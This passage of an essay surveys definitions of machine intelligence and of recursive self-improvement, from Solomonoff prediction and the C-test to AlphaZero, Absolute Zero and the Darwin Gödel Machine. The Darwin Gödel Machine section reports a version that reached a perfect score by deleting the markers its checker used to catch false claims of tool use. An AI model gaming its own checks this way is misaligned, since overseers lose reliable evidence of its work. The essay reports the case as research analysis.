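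We can measure how badly the observer predicts by adding $-\log_2 q$ bits to its loss whenever a state occurs to which it gave probability $q$. A confident correct forecast adds almost nothing, a fifty-fifty guess adds 1 bit, and a confident mistake adds a lot. The total loss over the six states is about 2.7 bits, most of it from the first "off". However long the caretaker keeps up the pattern, the total stays below 2.9 bits, because the correct program always keeps its 32 units of weight. When all programs are included, the same reasoning shows that the total loss can never exceed the length of the shortest program that produces the data, so the predictor incurs loss while learning a regularity and almost none afterwards.

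Like AIXI, this predictor isn't computable, and its early forecasts depend on the reference machine. But a poor choice of machine does less harm here. The predictor can't get stuck as an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can, because its forecasts don't affect the data it receives. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to its total log loss.

### Compression as a measure of intelligence

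The quantity $-\log_2 q$ is also the length of a code in bits. Standard coding methods turn any predictor into a compressor that uses roughly that many bits for each symbol, and a receiver with the same predictor can recover the original data. Our observer could store the six lamp states in about 3 bits instead of 6. Conversely, a compressor that gives some continuations shorter codes than others is in effect predicting that those continuations are more likely. The claim that intelligence is prediction is therefore nearly the same as the claim that it is compression.

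In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) list compression tests among the alternatives to the Turing test. In the late 1990s, David Dowe and Alan Hajek proposed adding compression exercises to the Turing test. According to *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), this was partly to answer the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man who doesn't know Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. A book with a reply to every possible remark would be enormous, so requiring compression counts against it, as it would against Ned Block's list of conversations.

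The Hutter Prize rewards programs for compressing human knowledge in text form. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose a test of current AI models that combines compression with repeated prediction. They argue that basing the test on the mathematics of randomness avoids the human-centred questions and expected answers of other tests.

One objection to defining intelligence as the ability to find patterns is that some people seem highly intelligent although they excel at only a few things, and finding patterns may not be one of them. Defenders reply that finding patterns also requires other abilities, such as memory to store observations and deduction to check a hypothesis against them. This supports treating skill at finding patterns as a good sign of other abilities in minds built like ours, but it doesn't show that they are the same ability.

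Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also distinguish prediction from explanation. A weighted average of the predictions from Newton's, Einstein's and Ptolemy's theories might be very accurate, but it wouldn't itself be a theory. Solomonoff's predictor predicts using such averages. Someone who thinks intelligence involves understanding would want a test that requires the single best explanation.

### The C-test and its results

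José Hernández-Orallo designed his C-test (C for "comprehension") for this purpose. Its questions look like those in IQ tests, but a computer generates them and mathematics determines their difficulty. Since Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, he used a version due to Leonid Levin that also counts running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p \text{ prints } x}\bigl\{\ell(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p)\bigr\}.$$

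Doubling a program's running time raises its score as much as adding one bit to its length. This makes the measure computable. Once we have found one program that prints $x$ with a score of, say, 14, any program with a lower score must be shorter than 14 bits and finish in fewer than $2^{14}$ steps, which leaves only finitely many to try.

The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between one series that runs backwards and another that runs forwards two letters at a time. The series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. Hernández-Orallo admitted a series only if its simplest pattern explained every letter and had no alternative of similar complexity. This requirement mostly solves the problem that a complicated formula can continue 2,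 4, 6, 8 with 58. It also makes the choice of reference machine matter less.

Calculated difficulty is especially useful for testing machines. Psychologists call a question hard when few people get it right, but there is no average machine, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) note in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. A programmer can write a program that answers the hard questions correctly but fails the easy ones.

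Hernández-Orallo gave people series with complexities from 7 to 14, because series below 7 looked trivial and series above 14 were hard even for the designers. People's scores correlated strongly with their IQ test scores. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report this without a coefficient or the number of participants, and they describe the procedure as amateur. They add that results on many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that the C-test measures something in humans that IQ tests also measure.

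A student project showed that this implies little about machines. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program that took IQ tests, with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. A third-year undergraduate wrote it as a quarter of a semester's work. It looked for arithmetic and geometric progressions, squares, cubes, Fibonacci numbers and a few other patterns, and guessed at random when it had no method. On some IQ tests it beat the human average of 100. It also scored slightly better than humans on the C-tests and solved some of the more complex items.

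People who are good at continuing series tend to be good at many other things, but this program could do almost nothing else. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the C-test measured at most part of intelligence, but they held that the experiment did not count against the underlying theory of induction. That second claim seems right, because the program had methods for only a short list of patterns and would have failed on most of the sequences that Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns.

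### Why the designers turned to interaction

By 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had moved to tests in which a subject acts and receives rewards. One reason was that an animal, or a machine that doesn't understand language, can't follow the instruction to continue a series. Hernández-Orallo had already suggested giving such subjects one question at a time, with the right answer or a reward after each guess. The other reason was that interactive tests cover more abilities. A subject in an active environment has to model its surroundings and also plan, choose what to attend to and remember what happened. Much of this is unnecessary for a good score on the C-test.

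Their proposed test is meant for subjects of any speed or ability. It adjusts the difficulty during the test, and the examiner can stop at any time and get an approximate score. In one of their examples, a ball appears in one of three cells, and a chimpanzee gets a banana for pressing the matching button. The ball's next position is random whatever the chimpanzee does, so this game is no more interactive than the coin game. Other environments would let actions change what comes next. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) describe a prototype in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test*.

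The student program is a better argument for variety than for interaction, because someone could presumably write an equally short program that solved only a few kinds of maze. The case for interaction depends on whether written questions can test planning and attention.

### Recent definitions without a world

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, argue that a tester should judge a system only from its inputs and outputs, as engineers do when they treat a device as a black box. They take knowledge, reasoning and learning to be the components of intelligence, and combine them in a sum:

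$$I = \alpha\, s(W, W^*) + \frac{\beta\, s(W_{\text{goal}}, W')}{\gamma\, t} + \delta\,\frac{\partial W}{\partial D} + \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial D} - \zeta\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial D} .$$

Here $s$ measures how similar two states of the world are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term compares the system's model of the world, $W$, with the real world, $W^*$. The second compares the system's goal state with $W'$, the state its plan would produce, and divides the similarity by the planning time $t$. The other terms measure how much the model, the planning method $f$ and the speed improve with new data $D$. The Greek letters are weights that the tester chooses.

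No term in the formula requires interaction. The system applies its plan to its own model, and if the model is wrong, Sritriratanarak and Garcia count that as a failure of knowledge, not of reasoning. If a tester sets every weight except $\alpha$ to zero, the formula measures only knowledge, which even a closed system could have. But the formula is poorly suited to the black-box method, because $W$ is inside the system, where the tester can't observe it. Sritriratanarak and Garcia admit they don't know how to measure the terms, and they suspect an objective, absolute test of intelligence is impossible.

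Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, starts from the observation that programs that make pictures often have no clear environment, goal or reward. He defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to generate further examples of it. Let $S$ be the given examples, $\hat S$ the generated ones, and $F$ a set of judges who each rate an item between 0 and 1. A scoring rule $\sigma$, such as the average, summarises a judge's ratings. The system is $\varepsilon$-intelligent with respect to the concept if

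$$\sup_{f \in F}\bigl|\sigma(\{f(x) : x \in S\}) - \sigma(\{f(x') : x' \in \hat S\})\bigr| \le \varepsilon .$$

Suppose two judges rate drawings for how closely they resemble those of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. The first gives real frames an average of 0.9 and a program's imitations 0.85. The second gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The larger gap is 0.2, so the program passes at a tolerance of 0.25 and fails at 0.1.

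Ng presents the Turing test and the C-test as special cases of his definition. He also calls Legg and Hutter's intelligence a "facet" of his own, in which the concept is "behaviour that earns the most reward in this environment" and the reward signal is the judge. This version covers one environment at a time and omits the weighted sum over environments that made Legg and Hutter's measure general. It still involves interaction, because which behaviour belongs to the concept depends on how the environment responds. Ng's definition allows interaction but doesn't require it.

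A more basic problem with Ng's definition is that it counts copying as intelligence. If a system returns the exact examples it received, each judge rates both sets the same, so the gap between the ratings is zero. By the formula, a photocopier is therefore perfectly intelligent about any concept that can be put on paper. Ng accepts that systems that rely on memorisation can qualify, and that a system can be intelligent without being able to learn. He disagrees here with the researcher François Chollet, who emphasises efficient learning. Requiring new outputs would exclude the photocopier, but judges who rate one item at a time can't enforce that rule.

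The third proposal replaces human judges with the systems themselves. Hernández-Orallo (2020) had argued that machines should take over from humans in such tests, both as the models to imitate and as the judges. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, turns a similar idea into a ranking. An agent of type $B$ talks to a partner who is, with equal probability, another $B$ or an $A$ pretending to be one. $B$ asks what it likes and then guesses which. If it can't do noticeably better than chance, $A$ ranks at least as high:

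$$A \ge_\varepsilon B \quad\text{if}\quad \Pr[B \text{ guesses correctly}] \le \tfrac12 + \varepsilon .$$

The idea is that $A$ can do everything $B$ can do, as far as $B$ can tell. $A$ ranks strictly higher than $B$ if $B$ can't also pass for $A$.

This definition is a borderline case. The conversation is an interaction, since $B$'s questions affect the answers it gets and it can use those answers to choose its next question. But neither speaker has an environment beyond the other, and the only goals are recognition and disguise.

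Mitropolsky acknowledges that a ranking should be *transitive*, meaning that if $A$ ranks at least as high as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ ranks at least as high as $C$. He proves informally that his ranking has this property, but only for a special class of agents in a modified test where the judge may consult a fresh copy of itself. In March 2026 his experiments with leading AI models were still under way.

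Mitropolsky also assumes, wrongly, that any two agents can be ranked against each other. Two very simple programs could each have a secret phrase and recognise their own copies by asking for it. Neither could pass for the other, so neither would rank at least as high as the other. For the same reason, a brilliant agent that knew neither phrase couldn't outrank either program. Mitropolsky suggests letting the imitator question a copy of the judge beforehand, which would help if the copy revealed the phrase. Even so, recognising one's own kind can depend on quirks that have little to do with intelligence.

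### Whether a predictor without goals can be intelligent

The most common objection to predictive definitions is that a pure predictor has no goals and so does nothing. In Chen's example, a student on the way to school predicts that she will be late. The prediction explains how she knows this, but not why she starts to run. He adds that the definition makes two people equally intelligent if they forecast rain equally accurately, even if only one of them takes an umbrella. It would also count weather-forecasting systems as intelligent.

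The weather system is the easiest of these cases to answer, because it forecasts only one kind of event and would score low on a test that covered every kind of sequence, just as Deep Blue does on Legg and Hutter's measure. The person without the umbrella may like getting wet. A supporter of the predictive view can separate intelligence from wanting things, as Sritriratanarak and Garcia do when they point out that a simple control system has a goal and may still decide badly. Legg and Hutter's agents don't need goals of their own either, since the environment supplies the reward.

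A stronger version of the objection is that choosing well is an intellectual skill distinct from forecasting. A program trained only on beginners' chess games might predict the next blunder perfectly without being able to identify the move the player should have made. Supporters can reply that we should ask the program a different question, such as "If White moves the knight and both sides then play perfectly, who wins?" Anyone who could answer this for each of White's legal moves could play perfectly by comparing the answers.

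But answering that question reliably requires working out what perfect play is, and that is planning. The reply therefore defends fixed questions but gives up the claim that prediction alone is enough. An examiner can ask about hypothetical moves on paper, and the system can do all the planning internally. Forecasting whatever data happen to arrive is not enough, however, and a system that had only ever watched might not be able to learn the answers.

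Chen takes a middle position. His Extended Predictive Hypothesis defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. He considers it the most satisfactory definition for comparing humans with machines. It lets him distinguish the two people who forecast rain, but it also brings back much of what the predictive view left out, because benefiting from a forecast usually means acting on it. The problem of the child who dislikes marshmallows returns too, because we can't decide whether the person without the umbrella failed to benefit unless we know whether they minded getting wet.

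## Definitions of self-improvement that exclude outside information

Definitions of self-improvement also differ on whether a system may use outside information. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, observes that people use the term *recursive self-improvement* in very different ways. They agree that it involves feedback, in which an AI model's abilities help to produce better models, but some apply the term to any such feedback and others only to feedback that is strong enough. Both usages allow a system to learn about the world as it improves. A stricter definition excludes such learning and requires a closed system to improve on its own.

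### Mahoney's question

The strict definition grew out of a question that Matt Mahoney (2008), a data compression programmer, put to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, he asked for a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, where agents change at random and a fitness function they didn't choose determines which survive. He also ruled out models in which agents receive outside information about how to improve. "They have to figure it out for themselves," he wrote. If nobody could build even a simple model of this kind, he saw little reason to believe that humans were about to improve themselves this way.

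When Stuart Armstrong suggested some simple models, Mahoney explained that the parent must have sole authority to decide which of its children are fitter. It is hard to find a test that a parent can use on a child more intelligent than itself. Winning an election or making a blockbuster film would not work as a test, because voters or filmgoers do the judging, and each group is collectively more intelligent than any of its members. Mahoney therefore looked for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes or finding a shorter program that outputs a given copy of Wikipedia.

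Chess was another candidate. An agent could make a randomly altered copy of itself and play against it, and the loser would die. After many rounds, the survivor should play very well. But a copy might not accept the rules and might kill its opponent after losing its queen. Even if every agent played fairly, improvement would stop once they had solved chess.

Larger and larger factoring problems would avoid this ceiling, but Mahoney objected that no problem is provably hard. The only reason to think factoring is hard is that many people have tried and failed to do it quickly. His objection is too broad, since mathematicians have proved that some problems are hard, including chess on arbitrarily large boards. But Mahoney needed a problem whose answers are quick to check, and nobody has proved that any problem of that kind is hard.

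### A definition that covers too much

In September 2008 Mahoney sent the list a draft paper with a formal definition and a self-improving program that he called "rather trivial". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises the definition. A goal is a function $G$ that scores every number a program might output. $P(t)$ is the output of program $P$ when it receives the number $t$ as input and runs for $t$ steps, or 0 if it hasn't finished by then. $P$ has the goal $G$ if, from some point on, extra time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually. Roughly, a program $Q$ improves on $P$ if both have the goal $G$ and $Q$ scores higher in the same time.

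The special input $-1$ makes a program print its successor. The first program, $P_1$, is recursively self-improving if

$$P_i(-1) = P_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \ge 1,$$

and each program in this endless sequence improves on the one before.

It is easy to write a program that meets these conditions but that hardly anybody would call an intelligence explosion. Suppose the goal is to output large numbers. Let program number $i$ output $t+i$, and let it respond to $-1$ by printing a copy of itself with $i$ raised by one. Once the programs have enough time to write down their answers, each program's output exceeds its predecessor's by exactly 1, forever, without any outside information.

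Denis (2008), a list member, raised a different problem in *A model of RSI*. He argued that "rewriting itself" is ill-defined because there is no substantial difference between a program and its data. A computer keeps both in memory, and a program that overwrites some of its own code gains only the use of those memory cells. He gave the example of a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The program keeps a changing list of the moves it still has to make. Someone who mistook this list for the program would think the program was rewriting itself, although the code that produces the list stays the same.

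Mahoney conceded that under his definition a program that rewrites itself is no different from a simple program with a goal, meaning one whose output would score higher if it could run longer. A fixed program can run $P_1$, have it print $P_2$, run that, and continue until time runs out, then output the best answer so far. From outside, the whole process looks like one program that does better with more time.

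He then tried to clarify his meaning with examples. He was inclined to count knowledge about how to gather and use knowledge better, books on how to write books, software that helps people write software, computers that help design faster computers, and genetically engineering humans to have larger brains. He wouldn't count machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, or economic development.

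Under one definition, recursive self-improvement uses no external information that wasn't available at the start. The agents must know their goal, know how to compute it, and be able to test whether they or their offspring are getting closer to it. In the cases this definition excludes, the agents and the larger system have different goals. A teacher's goals differ from a student's, and evolution favours competitive fitness while animals want to eat, have sex and not die.

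A system can judge its own progress and still receive information from outside. Most of Mahoney's favoured examples do both. People who write books on writing learn from readers, chip designers measure the chips that come back from the factory, and anyone who tried to engineer larger brains would need years of experiments. A sealed computer running a simulation of evolution receives nothing from outside, yet Mahoney excluded such simulations because the organisms don't choose the standard by which they live or die. He finished by asking how to express his idea as a property of Turing machines. A ban on outside input is fairly easy to express that way, but it doesn't pick out the examples he had in mind.

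### How much complexity a closed system can gain

One of Mahoney's arguments against recursive self-improvement was that a Turing machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, which is another name for Kolmogorov complexity. This is nearly true. Suppose program $p$ prints program $q$. To produce $q$, we can take the shortest description of $p$ and add a short instruction to reconstruct $p$ and run it. If that instruction takes $c$ bits, then

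$$K(q) \le K(p) + c.$$

If we applied this inequality once per generation, a million generations could add a million times $c$ bits. But there is a much shorter description of the last program. We need only the first program, the number of generations $n$, and an instruction to keep running the latest program until the count reaches $n$. Writing $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and marking where the number ends takes a few more, so

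$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + \log_2 n + 2\log_2 \log_2 n + c'$$

for some other constant $c'$. A million generations therefore add about 20 bits, plus about 9 to mark the end of the number and the fixed $c'$. According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney also proved a logarithmic limit of this kind, which implies that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

Peter de Blanc pointed out on SL4 that the complexity can nevertheless rise. He imagined a machine that outputs a copy of itself with a higher model number. There are infinitely many such machines, but only finitely many can be no more complex than the first, so one of them must output a machine more complex than itself. The program that outputs $t+i$ works the same way. Its code never changes, and the extra bits only encode which copy it is.

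Thomas McCabe (2008) answered in the same thread that de Blanc was correct but that it didn't matter much. The general theorem limits the complexity of an output to the combined complexity of the program and its input, plus a small constant. Any device in the real world receives very complex input, so the limit hardly constrains it. McCabe also thought that complexity was the wrong thing to measure. A billion PCs can do far more work than one PC, but their Kolmogorov complexity isn't vastly higher, because a description of one PC and the instruction "make a billion of these" describe nearly everything about them.

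The complexity argument limits what a machine can build from what it already has, as does Alexander's theorem that a creator working alone outranks its product. The argument applies to intelligence only if greater intelligence requires greater complexity.

### Why complexity isn't ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues against this assumption in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He accepts that a closed system without a source of true randomness can't increase its Kolmogorov complexity. (This is consistent with de Blanc's example if we describe the whole sequence of machines, since picking out one machine takes extra bits.) But he argues that a few million random changes to a program would increase its complexity enormously and almost certainly make it worse.

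In the opposite case, a short program produces something powerful. Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, builds a civilisation across many galaxies and studies mathematics for a very long time. The entire civilisation has a complexity of about 400 bits. A single human programmer has more, because specifying one particular brain takes far more than 400 bits, yet the civilisation would be much better at mathematics.

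A stronger version of the complexity argument uses the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve this for every program. If a solver gets the right answer for all programs up to some length, that length can't exceed the solver's complexity by more than a small constant. On this argument, a system must therefore take in complexity from outside to solve more cases. Yudkowsky objects that this treats an upper limit as a guarantee. A solver with 500 states would probably fail long before it reached the limit for programs with 500 states, and adding random bits raises the limit without helping the solver.

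The limit still holds, and Legg proved a similar one for prediction in 2006. A program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be roughly that complex, so a closed system can't keep expanding the range of sequences it can learn to predict forever. But a hand-written program is probably far from the best possible program of its complexity, so it may have plenty of room to improve. For example, a program that has recorded a hundred positions of a thrown ball and joins them with straight lines could replace the list with a parabola, which would make the program both shorter and more accurate.

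Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Later critics of the complexity argument point out that a chess program set to practise for one game has almost the same source code as one set to practise for a trillion, since only the number differs. Yet anyone who wants to play chess today would prefer the program that has already practised. Similarly, knowing a set of axioms doesn't mean knowing all the theorems that follow from them, so a machine that works out some of those theorems has improved without learning anything from outside.

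The same point answers a popular argument that a machine can't design anything more intelligent than itself. Yudkowsky compares this kind of argument to saying that Einstein's mother must have been an excellent physicist. Yampolskiy presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a program couldn't solve a problem until it rewrote itself, the rewriting would be part of how the original program solved it, so the original could solve it after all. This only works if "can solve" means "can solve eventually, with the help of everything it builds". In that sense, a program that needs a thousand years to design a fast successor was already as capable as that successor, but people usually care about what a system can do by a certain date.

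### What a successor can't work out

A closed system still can't learn facts that depend on the outside world. If somebody tosses a fair coin ten times outside the sealed room, a program inside has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing every result, and so does any successor it designs, however intelligent.

Information theory makes this precise. Let $X$ be the record of the tosses, $M_0$ the contents of the machine at the start, and $M_n$ its contents after $n$ rewrites. Let $I(X;M)$ be the number of bits that $M$ reveals about $X$ on average. If nothing enters the machine after the start except random numbers unrelated to $X$, then

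$$I(X; M_n) \le I(X; M_0).$$

A machine that begins with no information about the tosses never gets any. It also can't learn which warehouse aisle somebody will block tomorrow, beyond any clues in the program's initial data. It can still calculate the millionth digit of pi, because the definition of pi determines that digit.

Yudkowsky thinks that outside information adds nothing essential in mathematics. A closed system with unlimited memory could write out every possible sensory experience up to some length, along with its own reaction to each. The list would include any proof that somebody could have shown it. Looking at real stars would tell the system where it is in the universe, but wouldn't teach it any mathematics that it couldn't learn from a large enough simulation.

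This is true of a machine with unlimited memory but misleading about real ones. About $10^{301}$ different messages can be written in 1,000 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A short hint from a mathematician could save a real machine a search it would never finish. A ban on outside information therefore limits a real machine much more than an idealised one, even in pure mathematics.

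### Getting better at getting better

Other definitions focus less on where the information comes from than on how the system changes. Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels. *Self-modification* changes a program's code without making it better, as when a computer virus alters its code to avoid detection. *Self-improvement* makes a program better but keeps its basic algorithm, and usually brings diminishing gains. *Recursive self-improvement* makes the system better at improving itself, and can replace the original algorithm with a completely different one several times.

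An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can improve itself without doing so recursively in Yampolskiy's sense. If we apply it to its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster, then another 3 per cent, and after a few more rounds there would be nothing left to gain. Buying more memory doesn't count as recursive self-improvement either, although inventing a faster kind of memory would. In 2015, Yampolskiy regarded recursive self-improvement as purely theoretical, with no working examples.

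Yampolskiy leaves open whether self-improvement could happen in an isolated system or would need the internet, people or other machines. His definition therefore allows outside information, which Mahoney's excluded. It is also stricter in one way, because a truly recursive system's improvements must become more substantial over time. A machine that made a thousand major discoveries about its own design, each smaller than the last, might not qualify.

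Yampolskiy also needs a way to tell whether a general-purpose system has improved, since a change may make it better at chess and worse at poker. He suggests IQ tests suitable for machines. But a machine that selected its successors by their scores might produce specialists in IQ tests, a risk illustrated by the student program that did well on such tests. He acknowledges that testing for intelligence above one's own level is an unsolved problem.

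The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether there is a level of ability at which a system can improve itself without limit. He calls this *universality*, by analogy with the universal computer. Building one's equal isn't enough, because if a human built a human-level AI, which then built another, the series might never get beyond human level. Running faster isn't enough either, since a faster machine may only reach the same conclusions sooner.

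Hall takes seriously the view that unlimited self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy". One argument for this view is that decades of attempts had failed, including Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which seemed to work well at first but then stopped making progress. Another is that every learner needs some bias towards certain kinds of pattern. A stronger bias makes learning faster but also more limited, so any learner fast enough to be useful might soon get stuck.

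Hall nevertheless concludes that universality is possible, mainly because of the scientific community. Individual scientists forget, become set in their ways and die, but he sees no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn. Because scientists have different biases, the community can find one that suits the problem. He argues that if we could build a machine with human-level intelligence, we could build one that imitates the whole community.

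Hall's example of science doesn't support self-improvement in a closed system, even if he is right that science has no limit (which four centuries of progress can't prove). Scientists do experiments, and a community that had to stop observing in 1600 might have produced a great deal of mathematics but wouldn't have discovered radioactivity. Hall also compares a growing mind to a young animal that starts with little nibbles and later takes huge gulps, but an animal gets its food from outside. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a later paper by Yampolskiy, reports Hall's suggestion that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to work on itself, because it couldn't compete with companies such as Intel. Mahoney's condition excludes this kind of improvement through trade.

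### Improvement as a search

Wenyi Wang (a different researcher from Pei Wang) defines recursive self-improvement, or getting better at getting better, in a way that we can calculate with in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018). The system has a finite set of programs, each of which can generate other programs in the set, and a score for each program. It starts with one program, which generates another. If the new program has a better score, it replaces the old one, and otherwise the old one generates again.

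For simplicity, Wenyi Wang assumes that each program generates others with fixed probabilities, regardless of what happened before. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program, so lower is better. In this example, A is the best program.

| Program | Chance of generating A | B | C | D | Expected steps to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
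| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| D | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.06 |

B generates A three times out of four, so it needs about 1.33 steps on average. D can't generate A directly. It needs about 1.72 steps to generate B, which then needs another 1.33 to generate A. The score therefore directly measures only how good a program is at leading to better programs.

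Wenyi Wang tested the procedure on random sets of up to $2^{20}$ programs, just over a million. The starting program was equally likely to generate any program in the set, while each of the others could generate only between 10 and 100 of them. The expected number of steps to the best program grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. The system found the best program in all 100 runs on one of the largest sets.

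However, the simulation calculated all the scores in advance, which Wenyi Wang admits takes longer than searching every program for the best one. The system improves quickly because it starts with scores that indicate which programs are closer to the goal.

Picking out one program from $2^{20}$ takes 20 bits, and each verdict of "better" or "not better" from the scores supplies at most one. If each program is equally likely to be the best, a system that has received $k$ verdicts has at most a $2^k/2^{20}$ chance of having found it. Logarithmic growth is therefore about as fast as such a search can be, and all the information about the goal comes from the scores. Whether the system meets Mahoney's condition depends on whether it can calculate the scores from what it had at the start. If somebody outside supplies them, the system is receiving outside information, at most one bit per verdict.

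### Self-play from rules alone

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is close to the chess experiment Mahoney proposed in 2008. It began with the rules of chess and no human games. It played against itself, used the results to train a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves, and then played more games with the improved network. In 2018 DeepMind reported a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

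AlphaZero received no outside information during training, and it could detect whether it was winning. It seems to meet the conditions that Mahoney gave in September 2008, although he lists machine learning among the things that don't count. It fits his June question less well, because the programmers chose the goal and the rules. By Yampolskiy's standard, it improved itself but not recursively, since the learning algorithm stayed the same. A stronger network produced better games to learn from, which is the kind of feedback that Wenyi Wang's score measures, but chess still has the upper limit that Mahoney noticed.

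Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies self-play to reasoning about computer programs. One language model both invents problems and solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. An ordinary Python interpreter checks the answers. The model gets no reward for inventing a problem that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is one minus its success rate, so a problem that it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. This rewards the model for raising the difficulty as it improves, which keeps the system from running out of useful problems too soon.

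The average score of a coding model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on a set of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The "zero" in the name means that people supplied no problems or answers for this stage of training. But the model had already learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it by people. How Mahoney's phrase "not available at the start" applies therefore depends on when we say the system started. If it started after that earlier training, self-play improved a nearly closed system, but if it started before, most of what the system knows came from outside.

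### A machine that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change is an improvement. Jenny Zhang and colleagues, who presented the Darwin version in 2025, replaced proof with testing because proofs are impractical for most changes. Testing also avoids the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for machines that try to prove their successors trustworthy, but it gives much weaker assurance than proof.

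The system consists of a language model and the code that lets it read files, edit them and use tools. The model stays fixed, but the system changes the code around it, including the code it uses to make changes. It tests each new version on programming tasks, archives the working versions and builds further versions from them, usually favouring those with higher scores. It can also build on lower-scoring versions, which makes it easier to escape dead ends. Its score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

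This system satisfies part of Yampolskiy's definition better than AlphaZero does, because it changes its own method of improvement. Editing its own code is a programming task, so a version that programs better should also be better at producing its successors. But the benchmarks don't measure that ability directly, whereas Wenyi Wang's score would. The fixed language model also limits how far the changes can go.

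The Darwin Gödel Machine fails Mahoney's test because people wrote its tasks and checks, so every score gives the system information about what they wanted. Keeping that judgement outside the system makes sense, because an agent with sole authority over its own test may find it easier to change the test than to improve. In one experiment meant to stop the system from falsely claiming that it had used tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims. Mahoney had a similar worry about the chess player that kills its opponent after losing its queen.

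### Whether a simulator counts as an environment

Whether AlphaZero is a closed system when it plays chess against itself depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The part of the program that chooses moves makes a move, sees the reply and has to respond to the new position. The board is its environment if we draw the boundary around that part alone. But the board and the opponent are both inside the same machine, so if we draw the boundary around the whole machine, it has no interaction with an environment and is closed.

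A definition of self-improvement can forbid outside information and still require interaction. Mahoney set both conditions in his June question, which asked for agents in a simulated environment with no help from outside. The agents interact within the simulation, and the ban on outside information applies to the simulation as a whole.

A program trained in a simulator can learn only what the simulator's rules imply. AlphaZero trained under the exact rules of chess, so what it learned by playing itself also worked against Stockfish. The software that checks Absolute Zero's answers is equally reliable about what a Python program does, because it runs the program. But a simulated warehouse may not match a real one. If its designers assumed that forklifts can turn in a space where real ones get stuck, the program could practise indefinitely and only get better at sending forklifts into that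 space. It could not discover the mistake from the simulation alone, but a test with a real forklift would reveal it.

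## Whether interaction measures anything that fixed questions miss

Examiners can test a program by letting it run a real warehouse for a month or by giving it a written exam about warehouses. In principle, they could rewrite either kind of test as the other, so a long enough exam would tell them everything they could learn from the month, even though the month looks more informative.

### Rewriting each test as the other

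In Legg and Hutter's setting, a fixed question is an environment that lasts one step. The question is the first observation and the answer is the action. The environment gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and no reward after that. A fifty-question exam is an environment of fifty steps that presents question 2 whatever the agent answered to question 1. The exam isn't interactive in the strict sense, but their formula still applies to it.

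The rewriting also works in the other direction. Since a policy covers every possible history, an examiner could ask "What would you do after this history?" about each one and write down the answers. From the completed list, the examiner could calculate how well the agent would do in any environment with the same actions and observations, without ever letting it act. (This doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. If the agent is a program, the examiner can load each history into a fresh copy and see which action comes out.)

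The list would be far too long. With two possible actions and two possible observations, each step can go four ways, so there are

$$4^{20} = 1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776$$

histories of 20 steps. At one question per second, the exam would take about 35,000 years. An interactive test of the same length needs only 20 answers.

Asking about a random sample of histories wouldn't help much. If the agent always does the same thing after the same history, only $2^{20}$ of the $4^{20}$ histories, about one in a million, contain the actions it would have taken at every step. A random sample of a thousand histories therefore has roughly a one in a thousand chance of including any that the agent could reach. In an interactive test, the agent chooses its own actions, so it faces only situations it could reach.

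An invented history also gives the agent evidence it didn't have to look for. The examiner learns how the agent interprets that evidence, but has to combine answers about many other histories to learn whether the agent would have looked for it.

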